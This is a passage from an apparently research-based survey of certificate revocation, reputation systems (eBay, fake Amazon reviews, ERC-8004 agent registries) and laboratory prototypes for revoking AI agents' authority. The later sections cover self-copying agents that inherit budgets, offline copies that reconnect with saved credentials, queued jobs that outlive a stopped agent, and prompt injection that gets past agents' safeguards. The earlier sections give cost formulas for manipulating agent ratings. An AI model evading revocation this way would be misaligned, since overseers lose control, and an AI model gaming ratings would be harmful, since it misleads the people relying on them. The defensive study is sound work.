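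The check then fails when it is needed. To use a stolen key, a thief has to get between the user and the real website, for example by controlling the Wi-Fi in a café. From there the thief can usually also block the browser's request to the issuer. The browser gets no answer, accepts the certificate and shows the thief's page as secure.

Stapling lets a website fetch a recent signed statement from the issuer and present it with the certificate. This is faster and more private, but a thief can leave the statement out unless the certificate requires one. In 2015, only about 3 percent of certificates were hosted solely on servers that supported stapling. Liu and colleagues thought browsers should reject a certificate when they get no answer, partly because customers would then pressure unreliable issuers. Some browser makers instead concluded that checking during the visit added no security,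 and looked for ways to deliver the information beforehand.

### Lists delivered in advance

From 2013, Google sent Chrome a list of revoked certificates that Google had selected. An attacker on a café's Wi-Fi can't easily interfere with a list the browser already has, but Google capped the list at 250 kilobytes. Liu and colleagues found that it contained 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations, or 0.35 percent. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent versions contained about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 percent.

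The omissions matter less if Google includes the dangerous cases. In 2024 Chrome's developers said they had begun adding certificates whose recorded reason for revocation was a stolen or exposed key. But issuers and administrators often don't record a reason, and Mozilla says about half of all revocations have none. After Heartbleed, key compromise was recorded for only about 1.2 percent of the related revocations, although it should have applied to nearly all of them, so a list selected by recorded reason would have missed most of the certificates it was meant to catch.

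Mozilla's alternative, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates. Researchers proposed it in 2017, but by mid-2024 it needed about 26 megabytes of downloads every ten days, which was too much to enable it for all users. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, reduced the download size with a new compression method.

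On 31 October 2024 Mozilla's system counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. One bit for each live certificate would take about 113 megabytes. A clubcard instead uses two filters. The first stores $k$ bits for each revoked certificate. It recognises every revoked certificate but also wrongly flags about one in $2^k$ of the good ones. The second stores one bit for each flagged certificate, showing whether the flag was correct. For $n$ certificates, of which $r$ are revoked, the two filters need roughly

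$$rk + r + \frac{n-r}{2^k}$$

bits. With $k = 6$, this comes to about 75 million bits, or 9.4 megabytes. Schanck saved more space by building separate filters for each issuer, since some issuers revoke far more often than others and one that has revoked nothing needs hardly any space. The finished file was 7.0 megabytes.

Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025) listed that version for release on 1 April 2025. In August 2025 Mozilla said users were downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day, through a full 4-megabyte file every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours. It also said Firefox was the only browser with fast and complete revocation checking that didn't disclose users' browsing. Mozilla's bug tracker records a later rollout to Android.

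CRLite's coverage is still incomplete. In trials, it handled about 93 percent of Firefox's revocation checks. Another 5 percent involved certificates missing from the user's files, probably because the certificates were very new or came from private issuers, and 2 percent came from users who had no file yet.

More frequent updates require users to download more data. Schanck estimated that updates every six hours, with a new full file every 20 days, would take 493 kilobytes a day per user. With updates every two days and a full file every 180 days, the estimate fell to 150 kilobytes. A mass revocation could also make the file much larger. A hypothetical issuer with 180 million certificates would normally add about 0.3 megabytes, but would add 25 megabytes if it revoked a random half of them.

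### Ending online checks and shortening lifetimes

Issuers have been giving up the online checks (OCSP) that browsers couldn't rely on. Heise's *Schedule published* reports that in 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. In *Ending OCSP*, Let's Encrypt announced that its new certificates would stop including the address of its OCSP service on 7 May 2025 and that it would shut the service down on 6 August.

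The shutdown went ahead on that date. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025), Let's Encrypt said the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt could see from the requests which websites people at particular internet addresses were visiting, and a government could have compelled it to keep that information. The service also used considerable resources.

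The change may have left a gap in protection. A user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that released versions of Firefox were accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates, because new certificates no longer supported OCSP and CRLite did not yet seem to be blocking them. This is a single report based on a test site, but it illustrates the risk of retiring one revocation method before every relying party supports its replacement.

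The other fix is to let certificates expire sooner. In August 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days. A reply in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a thread on the issuer's support forum, gives an industry maximum of 47 days by 2029 and describes certificates of about six days as optional. Shorter lifetimes limit exposure. They also keep revocation lists small, because issuers can drop a certificate once it expires. Schanck thought a 90-day maximum might make full CRLite files unnecessary and reduce downloads to 107 kilobytes a day.

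Shorter certificate lifetimes make websites depend more on their issuer being available at renewal time. mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026), a software vendor's account of an interruption on 8 May 2026, says existing certificates continued to work but new ones and renewals failed. Most sites renew a 90-day certificate after 60 days, so they had 30 days to try again. If renewal also began two-thirds of the way through shorter lifetimes, a site with a six-day certificate would have two days to try again, and an agent with a five-minute credential would have 100 seconds.

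### Withdrawing trust from an issuer

When the issuer itself can't be trusted, browser makers can remove its root certificate, but that invalidates the certificates that depend on it, including those of websites that did nothing wrong. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) calls this the "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem.

Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, became the best-known test. In March 2017, Google's Chrome team proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates in stages because it believed Symantec had failed to supervise how they were issued. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, later that year. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, about 19 months after the proposal. That October, Mozilla postponed its own final step because more than 10,000 of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates.

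The case shows that relying parties can exclude even a very large issuer, which makes the threat of general rejection discussed earlier more believable. But browsers withdrew trust slowly enough for honest customers to move, which also gave everyone else 19 months when at least some of the suspect certificates still worked.

### What carries over to agents

Heartbleed was an unusually easy case for revocation, because the people who needed to request it owned the certificates and wanted to protect their own sites. Most still failed to request it within three weeks. Travellers are unlikely to be more diligent about agents they used once, so software should end an agent's authority automatically when its task is finished. Web certificates offer much less guidance for cases where the hotel wants an agent excluded and its operator objects, because certificate owners request many revocations themselves.

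Like Android's browsers, agents' relying parties may receive a revocation and fail to act on it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) reproduced a similar failure among gateways, the programs that admit or refuse an agent's calls. A receiver had confirmed and stored the revocation, but a network fault kept it from reaching half of the gateways, and 112 of 225 calls went through.

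Treating an unanswered revocation check as a pass may be somewhat less dangerous for the Lisbon hotel than for someone using café Wi-Fi. A thief with an agent's credential can contact the hotel from anywhere, but usually doesn't control the connection between the hotel and the issuer. The thief could flood the issuer with traffic or block that connection, but either is harder than setting up a fake Wi-Fi hotspot.

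The compressed lists would be hard to transfer at the scale some designers expect. If there were a trillion agent credentials, and issuers revoked them at the same rate as web certificates in October 2024, the 7-megabyte file would grow to about 7.8 gigabytes. A hotel could download only the parts for issuers it dealt with, but a five-minute agent credential would expire long before a 12-hourly update. CRLite also needs a list of all the good certificates to correct the first filter's false alarms. Certificate Transparency provides that information for websites, whose names are already public, but an equivalent log for agents could reveal who was using them and for what.

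A website's certificate can't sign other certificates, so only issuers can extend the chain. The tests by Liu and colleagues needed no more than three intermediate certificates. Agents, however, can extend their chains by delegating, without the issuer's knowledge. A hotel that checked only the last credential, as Firefox did for ordinary certificates in 2015, could therefore miss a revocation further up the chain.

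Fixing revocation on the web also depended on a few browser makers. Mozilla could add CRLite to Firefox without asking each user to choose a revocation system, and in March 2025 it changed its rules to press issuers to revoke promptly and prepare for mass revocations. An issuer that refused risked losing access to Firefox's users. With agents, the relying parties are hotels, airlines, banks and other businesses running their own software, and none of them can impose such a rule on the others. Large booking platforms or payment companies might be able to require revocation checks from the businesses they serve, but a hotel that took bookings directly would still have to set up its own checks.

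## Field evidence on reputation: online marketplaces and public agent registries

Online marketplaces have used reputation scores for strangers since the 1990s. In most, a single company runs the market, handles payments and can expel cheats. ERC-8004, a set of public registries for AI agents, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register, and almost anyone can post ratings. Researchers have now measured both, so we can compare how reputation works with and without somebody in charge.

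### What a good record is worth

Sellers with good records may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster, so a higher price does not prove that buyers are paying for the record. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomised field experiment that isolated the effect of the record. An established eBay dealer sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names he had created. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, a difference of 8.1 percent of the selling price.

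That discount is a real-world version of the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model. A cheat who comes back under a new name also loses this amount, which is fairly small. If a seller takes $20 for a lot and never posts it, selling as a newcomer then costs him about $1.62 on each later lot of the same value. He comes out ahead unless the discount lasts for 13 sales.

The dealer also sold under new names with and without negative feedback. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) reported in a working paper, *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, that one or two negative comments had no effect on prices, even though these names had few positive comments to offset them. Buyers apparently valued a long record but overlooked a little negative feedback on a short one. The experiment involved a single postcard dealer more than twenty years ago, so the 8.1 percent figure may not apply to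 booking agents. However, the random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that a record itself has value.

### Why ratings rise

Ratings help buyers choose only if they differ between sellers. On eBay, more than 90 percent of the sellers that researchers studied between 2011 and 2014 had ratings that were at least 98 percent positive. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces.

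Some of this rise could be real improvement. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the work, attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards. In its explanation, raters avoid bad ratings because giving one has unpleasant consequences for them, such as an argument with the seller. Future customers then start to read a merely good rating as a warning, which makes a good rating harmful too, so raters move up to the top score.

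The marketplace then added a new feedback system, which provided a test. Raters were candid while their answers were private, but ratings began to inflate when the answers suddenly became public.

Embarrassment doesn't stop software from leaving a negative review, but the firm behind a booking agent might still fear a bad review in return, or a lawsuit. Private ratings would reduce that pressure, but they would be harder for the scored party to contest because it could not see what it was accused of.

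### Bought reviews and bought seals

Some sellers on Amazon buy fake reviews to raise their ratings. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) collected data by hand from large private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers recruited reviewers, then tracked the same products on Amazon. Sellers bought fake reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings, according to the researchers' overview of this work, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. The fake reviews were associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's rating and number of reviews. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to estimate the effect on sales, which was large.

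Checking that the reviewer bought the product doesn't stop this. infoDOCKET's *Social Media* (2018), which reproduces a Guardian report, describes how the consumer group Which? found Facebook groups with up to 87,000 members between them. Reviewers bought the product with their own money so that Amazon would believe they were genuine customers, and the company selling it refunded them through PayPal after they posted a glowing review.

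The check makes fake reviews more expensive. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $6 to make and carries a $3 marketplace fee. The seller receives $20 from the sale and refunds it to the reviewer, so each fake review costs about $9, plus whatever the reviewer charges. The seller also has to find a different person with an Amazon account for nearly every review.

A certifier can fail as well. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and Edelman (2009) found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were less trustworthy than sites without one. A plausible explanation is adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from looking safe, so a certifier that checks applicants lightly will attract such sites.

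### How ERC-8004 works

Existing protocols let agents advertise their abilities and hand one another tasks. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, these protocols don't cover how an agent discovers unfamiliar agents or decides which ones to trust. The standard adds three registries, each a program with one copy on every participating blockchain.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token can point to a registration file listing the agent's name, description and services, but the owner can leave the file's address blank. Nobody has to provide a legal name. The owner can transfer the token, and because ratings attach to the agent's number, the new owner would take over the previous owner's record.

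The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each with a number, up to two labels such as "uptime" or "quality", and an optional link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment. Any blockchain address can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. A reviewer can mark a rating as withdrawn but can't delete it. Anyone can reply to a rating, so the scored party can answer a false one, though it can't remove it.

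The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator could repeat the work and forfeit a deposit if it reported the result wrongly. Under the standard, such checks are meant for high-stakes tasks and ratings for low-stakes ones.

The registries produce no official score. A hotel that wanted one would choose which reviewers and labels to count, and the program would return an average. According to the standard, counting every reviewer invites Sybil attacks, and other services are likely to emerge that judge the reviewers.

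In one example from the registry, someone gave agent 1380 on the Base blockchain a rating of 100 for "privacy" on 7 February 2026 (QuickNode, *Feedback #1*, 2026). The attached comment praises ERC-8004 as a well-designed standard but does not mention anything the agent did. QuickNode also reports that the comment's file does not match the fingerprint stored with the rating.

### Mostly empty registrations

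The most thorough study of the registries is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues. They collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from each registry's launch until 13 May 2026, along with the files linked from these records, the transaction fees, and payments through x402. They left out the Validation Registry because they found no working version on these blockchains.

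| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
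| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that declared a service. The abstract calls these services "live", but the analysis counts declared services, so even fewer may answer requests.

On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had valid registration files, but 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that blockchain, shared a single description of a trading agent. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents never had a registration file, and the top 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of agents. Concentrated ownership isn't always suspicious, since some platforms register agents for their customers. One such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

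OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026. It found that about 95 percent of 34,019 agents had no recorded clients, and that agents rarely rated other agents. A commenter objected that agents may do most of their work off the blockchain, which such a study would miss. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording anything. An agent without ratings may therefore still have customers, but a hotel couldn't learn this from the registry.

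### Ratings with no sign of a customer

Across the three blockchains, between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic systems for agents, attributes this to the registry's design, which authenticates who wrote a rating but makes it optional to include evidence that the rated agent did any work.

Reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had, and they wrote 5.1 percent of the ratings. The test could overcount customers because it accepted a payment to anyone, but it would miss those who paid by other means or used a free service.

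Perhaps more telling, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base (41 percent) had no registration file at the end of the study. Without that file, the registry didn't show what an agent offered or how to reach it, so it is hard to see how thousands of these agents could have won customers there.

The numbers in the ratings are difficult to interpret too. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some people seem to have rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 732 ratings under "revenues" average about 1,640, presumably because they report money, and all 2,946 ratings under "trade" are zero. The standard leaves scales and labels open so that developers can record whatever they need, but averaging all the ratings would mix review scores with what appear to be amounts of money.

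Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two blockchains were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Nearly all of the agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. If the scores measured quality, an agent should do about equally well on both.

### Who wrote the ratings

A new blockchain wallet needs money for transaction fees, and the blockchain records which address first supplied it. Xiong and colleagues followed these first payments back from each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source, even when the wallets were on different blockchains. They ignored funding from programs on the blockchain because many unrelated people can use the same program.

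Strangers can also share a source of funds. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one wallet, so two customers who withdraw money to new wallets could appear to be partners. A platform that gives new users a few cents for fees would create the same pattern. Tracing the money back through several wallets makes such coincidences more likely. Xiong and colleagues describe no step to exclude exchange wallets and give no error rate. The method can also miss cheats who fund each wallet from a different exchange, because those wallets would have no common source.

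One of their results may include false alarms. On Base, they flagged 92.6 percent of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence. They conclude that claimed proofs mean little because nobody verifies them. But 669 of the 770 ratings that claimed proof cited a payment that really took place, nearly always into the escrow account of a single trading platform, and at least 612 of those 669 were flagged. The reviewers may have been cheats paying themselves through the platform, or many may have been ordinary users whose wallets the platform or an exchange had funded. The payment records can't be used to tell which, because the money goes into a shared account and can't be matched to the agent that did the work.

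The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Of those wallets, 79 never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 almost three quarters of the time.

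However, anyone buying ratings would probably want a score higher than 70. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the groups may have been automated services grading agents in bulk, or people who cared little about reputation and were generating activity in the hope of a reward. The flagged ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81 percent of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, compared with 26 percent of all rated agents.

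Strong evidence indicates that most ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain came from automated campaigns. The exact share of dishonest reviewers is much less certain. On BNB Smart Chain, 59.2 percent of reviewers is only 45 wallets.

### The price of changing a score

Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, and an attacker wants the average to be $\tau$. If there is no limit on the size of a rating, one more is enough, provided its value is

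$$(n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The registry would accept that rating because its limit on the size of a rating is 10^38.

A reader could ignore ratings above 100 or below zero. An attacker who wanted to raise the average would then need

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

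perfect ratings. To raise an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 80 to 90, for example, takes 20 more, which cost 5.4 cents in total on Base. Among labels that seemed to use a scale of 100, the median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with what was at stake. Among agents on Base that had received x402 payments, the median income from those payments was $0.70, or 259 times the price of a rating. An attacker would gain only the extra sales from a better score, which could be worth much less than $0.70, but at 0.27 cents a rating, few extra sales would be needed to cover the cost. These calculations assume that readers average all reviewers' ratings, which the standard advises against. But the services meant to judge reviewers did not yet exist in any general form, so a careful reader would have had to build one.

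### Growth since May

The registries have continued to grow. An updated version of the survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. It also counted 505,567 ratings from 21,872 addresses, about 23 per address. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted more ratings, 527,270, by June, but it covered 26 blockchains, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

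On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which Shen and colleagues think is consistent with people opening wallets to collect tokens that projects give away to early users. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Counting addresses instead of agents would correct for the pattern on Avalanche but not for the one on BNB Smart Chain.

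Many ratings may also concern very few agents. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* counts 374,082 ratings on Base and reports that three quarters of them are for one agent and come from 62 addresses, which would be about 4,500 per address. TrustAgent is a vendor and no outsider has reviewed its figures, but the ratings are public, so the claim is easy to check.

The registry lets reviewers withdraw a rating, but they seem to do so rarely, at least in its early days. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and nobody had withdrawn any of them.

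### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard but did not build or test them. The easiest change is a common test of whether an agent is active, which would let search tools hide empty registrations. They also recommend a public list that fixes the unit and range of each label, so that people would not average stars with dollars. Some developers already enforce a scale of 0 to 100 in their own versions.

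They would also replace the average with a median or trimmed mean and limit how much one reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would keep the single rating of −155,000 from distorting the score. They would do little against large groups, because whoever writes more than half of an agent's ratings controls the median, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains.

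Requiring every rating to cite a real payment would help more, but how much depends on the size of the payment. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 payments through one x402 service on Base and found a median of 0.12 cents. At that price, the requirement would raise the cost of a fake rating on Base from 0.27 to 0.39 cents, and a seller secretly rating itself would get the payment back. Giving larger payments more weight would not solve this by itself. On 4 December 2025, the same service handled $103,687, of which at least 42 percent was the same money passing from one address to the next.

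Xiong and colleagues therefore also suggest making influence expensive, for instance by having reviewers post a bond that they lose if a dispute goes against them. Somebody would have to judge those disputes, as with bonds for agents. Finally, they would count all wallets with the same funding source, or the same verified identity, as one reviewer. Once cheats knew about the funding rule, they could avoid it by funding their wallets through several exchanges, while honest customers who share an exchange would lose most of their influence. Verified identity looks more robust, but reviewers would have to prove who they are to somebody, and the registries were designed to work without such proof.

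The standard's designers do not seem to have replied publicly. Xiong and colleagues say they disclosed their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and took its feedback into account, but they do not say what the feedback was. The standard itself partly answers the findings, since it describes the registry as a place to record ratings and leaves the scoring to others.

### Marketplaces and open registries compared

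Marketplace ratings were inaccurate even though marketplaces verified payments and could exclude users. Scores rose over time, and sellers could buy fake reviews. But eBay buyers still paid more to sellers with good records, and a fake review on Amazon involved a real purchase and a person willing to make it. The fake review in the example above cost $9, more than 3,000 times the price of a rating on Base. Amazon could also change its policy for every seller at once, while each reader of an open registry has to filter out fakes separately.

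The registries have one advantage, which is that the openness that made manipulation cheap also made it visible. Marketplaces rarely publish complete records of who rated whom, so He and colleagues had to search Facebook groups by hand, whereas Xiong and colleagues could download every registry rating and trace the money behind the reviewers.

Some of the difference may be due to the registries' age. They were less than four months old when Xiong and colleagues stopped collecting data, and the agents on them earned very little. Few genuine customers had a reason to write reviews, so there were almost no genuine ratings alongside the automated ones. Fees may also matter. A rating on Ethereum cost about twenty times as much as on Base, and Ethereum had by far the smallest share of flagged ratings. With only three blockchains, though, that could easily be a coincidence.

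None of these studies tests a registry with verified principals. Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity (a persistent entry on a blockchain) from economic identity (the party that gains or loses), and note that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity on the blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should also link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Ratings without these links failed, but the studies don't show whether adding the links would make ratings work.

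Verification would presumably make it harder for one person to pose as 80 reviewers. It would not stop real people from selling their opinions, as they did on Facebook, or from giving everybody full marks. It might also attract the wrong applicants if the verifier were careless, as with TRUSTe. Researchers could test verification fairly by having verified and unverified reviewers rate the same agents for the same tasks, then checking which group's scores better predicted the agents' behavior with their next customers. They would also need to know whether anyone relied on the scores. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether the manipulated ratings had cost anybody money.

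## Laboratory tests of revoking an agent's authority

Revoking a website certificate usually affects one owner's site, but an agent may work for several principals at once, pass tasks to agents at other firms, and leave queued jobs that run after it stops. In 2026 several small teams built prototypes to deal with these complications and tested them on machines they controlled, mostly with faults and cases they had chosen. The results therefore show whether a design can work, but not how well it would perform in real use.

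### Shared workers

Suppose the traveller and a colleague each authorise the same hotel-search agent, which passes payments to a payment agent. If the traveller withdraws their authorisation, the search agent should keep working for the colleague. A system that cancelled everything below the withdrawn authorisation would stop both agents, so the colleague would lose their booking too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegation as a graph $G$ in which each grant is an arrow. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of grants leads to it from a principal. Withdrawing a grant $e$ should then remove authority from

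$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which is the set of agents that some chain reached before the withdrawal and no chain reaches afterwards. In the example this set is empty. If the colleague had never authorised the search agent, it would contain both agents.

VERA has five requirements:

1. A revocation names the single grant that it withdraws, not an agent or everything below it.
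2. An agent that still has authority by another route keeps working.
3. An agent that has lost every route stops, even if a different company runs it.
4. A relying party can check the result from signed records it already holds.
5. Simultaneous revocations produce the correct joint result.

The last requirement is easy to get wrong. If the traveller and the colleague withdraw at the same moment, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will revoke nothing, because each time it treats the other person's grant as still authorising the search agent. On randomly generated graphs, this shortcut failed to revoke at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21 percent of cases.

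The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building programs from several agents. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always kept the agent running, while the simple cascade always stopped it. A method limited to one company's registry was correct for 49 percent of withdrawals. It failed in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have reached an agent in another company's domain, like the Lisbon sub-agent.

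These results largely follow from the definitions. The runs were also deterministic, so the 500 runs amount to 25 different cases. A survey of public LangGraph applications is better evidence that the problem is real. Of 47 graphs extracted from their code, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one parent, although the graphs show the flow of control, which is not always a grant of authority.

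VERA would be difficult to use among strangers. To check a revocation, the hotel needs a list of every agent that had authority beforehand, signed by a federation that all the companies belong to. The airline, the hotel and the sub-agent's firm do not share such a federation. The proof is also about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so the hotel could learn a good deal about other people's agents. Only the party that granted authority can sign its withdrawal, so a complaint from the hotel cannot trigger one. VERA also does not specify how the hotel learns of a revocation.

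### When a revocation counts as complete

Two of VERA's three designers studied that delivery problem in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the issuer's system queues a signed notice.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway confirms that it now refuses the agent.
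- **C5:** no forbidden action takes effect during a set period, according to records kept separately from the gateways' own.

Under this "outcome contract", a revocation is complete only when C0, C4 and C5 hold. The stages in between show progress, but the agent could still be fully able to act when a system reports "delivered" at C2 or C3.

The gateway test described earlier, in which 112 of 225 calls went through, ran on 16 rented servers in one Amazon cloud region, with four gateways behind each of two receivers. Liu and colleagues got the same result in each of 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of servers. No calls went through once they restored the link between the affected receiver and its gateways. The share of calls that went through reflects how the team had divided them between gateways, not how often such faults occur.

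Those calls followed a script, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own next step. It ran on the small model GPT-4.1 mini and attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The team revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice got no further than the receivers, all 344 of the agent's later calls went through, and it changed files or data 145 times. The two totals aren't directly comparable because a refused agent tends to give up sooner. The agent succeeded in only four of 60 task runs.

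Even a "complete" verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period named in advance. If the sub-agent can also reach the hotel through an unlisted gateway, the contract does not cover that route.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a way to revoke authority without delivering a notice. A parent agent signs a short, dated message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat whenever they authenticate. The relying party checks it with a stored copy of the parent's public key and its own clock. Once somebody shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and its sub-agents soon lose access. The longest exposure is

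$$W_{\max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon,$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the oldest heartbeat that relying parties accept, $\Delta_h$ is the interval between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ allows for differences between clocks. With the recommended settings this is about 40 seconds, or 80 calls for an agent making two a second.

Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction in exposure compared with OAuth, which matches the 3,600-second life of a one-hour token divided by 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute credential, the reduction would be 7.5-fold. In effect, the scheme uses very short-lived credentials renewed by the parent agent rather than the issuer.

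In tests with agents running on GPT-4o mini, revocation spread through 49 agents on four levels within the predicted time. Agents made no tool calls after revocation even when malicious instructions had got past their other safeguards. The checks made tool calls take 0.71 percent longer. Deochake, who designed the system and took these measurements, works for SentinelOne, a security company.

The scheme has three limitations. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and only an ordinary revocation notice sent over the network can stop this. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware to make such theft unlikely. The scheme also can't distinguish a parent that has lost its connection from one that has been shut down, so a server fault could lock out the traveller's sub-agent halfway through a booking. Finally, the hotel must already have the parent's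 public key, which is more likely between regular partners than between strangers.

Liu and colleagues simulated ten mechanisms for their gateway study, including a heartbeat design. The heartbeat design failed their criteria because it left no explicit record of a revocation and needed 12 messages per gateway, over their limit. They reported that their own design, which combines direct notices with repairs from other gateways, passed when a fifth of the notices were suppressed but failed when half were, because it used 9.5 messages per gateway against a limit of 8.1. The simulations used simplified versions of each mechanism, and a different limit could have changed which ones passed.

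### Agents that are copied, replaced or restored

Revocation becomes harder when the agent named in a grant can rewrite or copy itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and makes two modified copies. Each copy passes a safety check and inherits the original limit, so together they can spend 200. If the principal revokes the original's authority, a copy that was offline may reconnect with a saved credential. Restoring an earlier version could also bring back a budget that the agent had already spent.

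The proposed remedy is a ledger outside the agent's control. Every version gets a new identity and a record of its full ancestry, even if its code is identical to an older version's. When one version replaces another, a single transaction shuts out the old one and activates the new one, so the two are never authorised at once. When an agent forks, the copies divide what remains of its budget and permissions. After a principal revokes an ancestor, the ledger blocks every descendant at its next controlled action, even if that descendant never received a notice. A restored version counts as new and does not regain its old authority. Someone outside the agent's control must approve each successor.

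The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases through each of two interfaces, and a separate checker rejected all 28 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. They interrupted the ledger at 16 points while it was saving a replacement, and exactly one version was active after every restart. They then connected the ledger to two public projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies its own code, but tested only one new version from each.

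The prototype does not verify public-key signatures or authenticate whoever sends it a command, so a real deployment would have to add both. It also does not allow two agents to merge, and mergers cause problems for reputation scores as well. Most importantly, the ledger, like AULA's checkpoints, controls only the actions that pass through it.

### Work already in the queue

Jobs that an agent has handed to other systems can continue after every copy of the agent has been stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a job in a remote queue and made a reservation with a provider. The user cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, the issuer revokes the token, and the agent's process ends. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a purchase, for which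 the user would still be billed.

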